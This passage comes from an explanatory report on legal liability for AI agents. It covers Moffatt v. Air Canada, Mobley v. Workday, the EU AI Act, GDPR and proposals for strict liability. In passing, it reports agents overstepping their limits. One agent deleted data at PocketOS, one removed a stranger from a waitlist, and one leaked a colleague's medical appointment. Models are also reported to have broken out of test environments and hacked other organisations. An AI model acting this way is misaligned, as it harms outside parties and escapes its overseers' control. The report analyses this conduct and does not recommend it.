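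The tickets would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the tribunal awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The decision is a weak precedent. The tribunal's rulings don't bind courts, Moffatt had no lawyer, and the airline sent an employee who produced neither the contract it relied on nor any information about the chatbot. The tribunal therefore never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. In a message to other law academics, Hedley called the analysis rather superficial (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024). Sookman later wrote that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

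#### From statements to actions

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. An agent that acts can do harm without making any statement:

- If Air Canada's agent had cancelled Moffatt's ticket by mistake, Moffatt could have sued for breach of contract, without having to prove that anyone was careless.
- If the agent had paid a refund against company policy, the airline would have lost the money and would have had to ask Moffatt for it back.
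- If the agent had harmed a stranger, as when an agent removed someone from a gym's waitlist, there would have been neither a contract nor a statement to rely on. The stranger would need another basis for a claim.

Older cases partly fill this gap. Sookman cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed. He also quotes a Canadian judgment that drew on his textbook: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." The American court reasoned that a computer does only what its programmers direct. That is less true of a language model, but the company still chooses to connect the model to its payment system.

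In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether a trading platform had the right to reverse cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. A party can sometimes escape a contract made by mistake if the other side knew about the mistake. Programs don't know anything, so the judges considered what the programmer had known and intended, and ruled against the platform. They could rely on the programmer's knowledge because the program followed fixed rules. The developer of a language model has no particular trade in mind, so it is unclear whose knowledge would count if an agent bought something at an absurd price.

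### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, in 2023. He is Black and over 40 and has a disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and received only rejections, often within minutes. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. No court has found that the software discriminated against anyone.

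US discrimination laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley argues that Workday, the company rather than its software, became an agent of its customers when they let the software screen applicants. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he does not claim Workday was going to employ him.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to proceed on this basis. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she distinguished Workday from the makers of spreadsheets and email programs, to whom employers delegate no responsibility. Workday's tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others. If that reasoning holds, the vendor of a hiring agent that searches for, compares and rejects candidates by itself would be easier to sue than the vendor of a simple filter. The developer of the underlying model might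 still be treated more like a spreadsheet maker.

Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Disparate impact means that a practice excludes one group more than others without a sufficient business reason, even if nobody intended it. This theory suits AI cases because plaintiffs don't have to show why the software rejected them.

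In May 2025 the court conditionally approved a nationwide collective action that applicants aged 40 or over can choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the requirement for this approval as a low bar. Court filings put the number of applications rejected using Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion. This is not a count of victims, because one person can send dozens of applications, many applicants are under 40, and employers reject most applicants for any job.

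#### The June 2026 ruling

On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims against Workday under California's employment discrimination law. Workday had argued that the law does not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs that are also outside it. Lin held that the law can apply because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she also rejected the argument that Workday is liable only if its customers are. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in the discrimination.

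The judge also let a plaintiff argue that the software uses signs of illness, such as career gaps, to screen out people with disabilities. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not followed the procedure for adding it.

In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday argues that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts agree. The plaintiffs could therefore lose the age claims on appeal even if they prove that the tools disadvantaged older applicants.

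Plaintiffs may also struggle to prove bias. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The ruling puts plaintiffs at a disadvantage, since they can't run the tests themselves without access to the software. But if companies were forced to disclose such tests, some might stop testing.

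### How the EU AI Act fits agents

The EU AI Act sets duties that companies must meet even before anyone is harmed. Authorities can fine a company that breaks them, but the Act gives people who are harmed no right to compensation.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but that its heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems. These are systems that serve as safety components of regulated products or are intended for certain sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring. A hiring agent is therefore normally high-risk, while a grocery-shopping agent normally isn't. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough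 if the provider's other materials suggest such uses.

The Act doesn't directly require that an agent do what its user wants. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance in both. Gardhouse and colleagues consider these poor proxies for an agent's performance. Accuracy requires a right answer, and there may not be one when an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency against fairness. Consistency usually means that accuracy and robustness stay the same over time, so it has the same weakness. Robustness fits agents best, but the Act applies it mainly to technical faults, for which it suggests backup systems and fail-safes. An agent may reach its goal in a harmful way without having a technical fault.

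This criticism is strongest for open-ended tasks. Accuracy is a sensible requirement for an invoice agent, which either pays the right supplier the right amount or doesn't.

#### Light duties for deployers

The company that deploys an agent chooses its tools and permissions, which largely determined the damage in the PocketOS deletion. Yet Gardhouse and colleagues find that monitoring and keeping logs are the only duties on deployers of high-risk systems that bear on performance. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff and, for decisions with significant effects, explain the system's role to the people affected. A company could fulfil all these duties and still give an agent far more access than it needs.

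On fairness, the Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. This applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or certain insurance decisions. A private employer with a hiring agent is exempt from this assessment, although hiring is a high-risk use. The Act also lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, provided they delete it afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this deletion requirement suits a single test better than the repeated testing agents need. In the shopping experiments, a model's preferences changed within weeks, which supports their argument.

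None of the EU's duties for high-risk AI apply yet. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

#### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

Separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already apply, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The first test of these duties concerns the incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent requests for information and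 is assessing the replies.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during internal tests. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A company could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales, but none of that money would go to the organisations that the models hacked.

### Data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to agents that handle personal data, whether or not they are high-risk. Its main duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data. When Dana's agent disclosed her cardiology appointment to a client, the controller was probably her employer, because the agent was doing the company's work. The employer has to limit personal data to what the task needs and use it only for purposes compatible with the one it was collected for. It may also have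 to report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours, and Dana could claim compensation for any harm she suffered.

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before risky processing, describing the data, the purposes and the safeguards. This is difficult when an agent chooses its own steps, because the company may not know in advance which files the agent will open. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that such assessments work for agents only if companies keep updating the assessments. A deployer may also have to check whether the model's developer obtained personal data lawfully, but often lacks the information to do so. Limiting an agent's access would make both the assessment and this check easier.

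The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person, such as rejecting a job application. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency makes such a decision itself if lenders rely heavily on its score. Under this reasoning, as under Mobley's theory, a supplier can be responsible for a decision that its customer formally makes.

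### Singapore's voluntary framework

IMDA's framework for agents is voluntary. A company does not break the law just by ignoring its advice on permissions or approvals, but Singapore's contract, negligence and data-protection laws still apply to any damage. A court could also consider the framework when deciding what a careful company would have done.

A voluntary framework is easier to revise than a law. IMDA added its passage on groups of agents within months, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before companies used agents widely. But careless companies, which need the advice most, have the least reason to follow it. For now the two differ less in practice, because a company that deploys a hiring agent in Germany doesn't yet have to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties either.

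### Do agents need new liability rules?

The best argument for relying on existing law is that courts have long held companies responsible for what their software does. In *Moffatt*, a passenger got money back under an ordinary rule about careless statements. In *Mobley*, a decades-old definition of "employer" may turn out to cover a software vendor. These general rules don't depend on how an agent works, so legislators don't have to rewrite them when the technology changes. A deployer that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes also has a reason to limit what the agent can do, even if no regulator prescribes how.

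The best argument for new rules is that replacing a person with an agent could leave victims with fewer rights. If a clerk carelessly sends a customer's file to a stranger, the employer is generally liable, even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. If an agent does the same, there is no careless employee, so the victim may have to show that the deployer itself was careless. A deployer that tested its agent and limited its access might owe nothing. Courts could close this gap, but are not required to, by treating an agent's mistakes like an employee's.

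Strict liability, which makes the deployer pay for harm whether or not it was careless, would close the gap by law. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $25,000 a year but causes $50,000 of harm to outsiders, and a $20,000 control would cut the harm to $10,000. If the deployer is liable only for carelessness, it buys the control and makes $5,000, while outsiders bear the remaining $10,000 of harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $5,000 a year even with the control, so it would stop using the agent. This is the better result because the control and the remaining harm together cost $30,000, more than the agent earns.

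But strict liability only for agents could push companies towards more harmful alternatives. If a simple script did the same job and caused $15,000 of harm to outsiders without anyone being careless, the company would have a reason to use it, even though the agent with the control does less damage.

Several companies may also share the blame. In *Governing AI Agents*, Mohanty (2026) concludes from interviews, mostly with people at technology companies, that there is no settled way to divide responsibility among the companies involved. He also expects existing rules to deal with many of the risks. Gardhouse and colleagues think regulators have to change course, partly because the companies that know most about a model do not see how an agent uses it. A victim outside these companies has less information than any of them.

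Few court cases have tested either position. Existing law looks adequate when a company's own agent harms a customer who has a contract and a record of what happened. It looks weaker for people who have no contract with the company or can't get the evidence. Better access to logs and test results would help them under either kind of liability, though *Mobley* shows how hard that access can be to get.

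The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, doesn't require proof of carelessness, and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so a consumer whose family photographs disappeared because of a defective agent could have a claim against its maker. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help a user whose agent overpaid for eggs or an applicant rejected by a biased agent.
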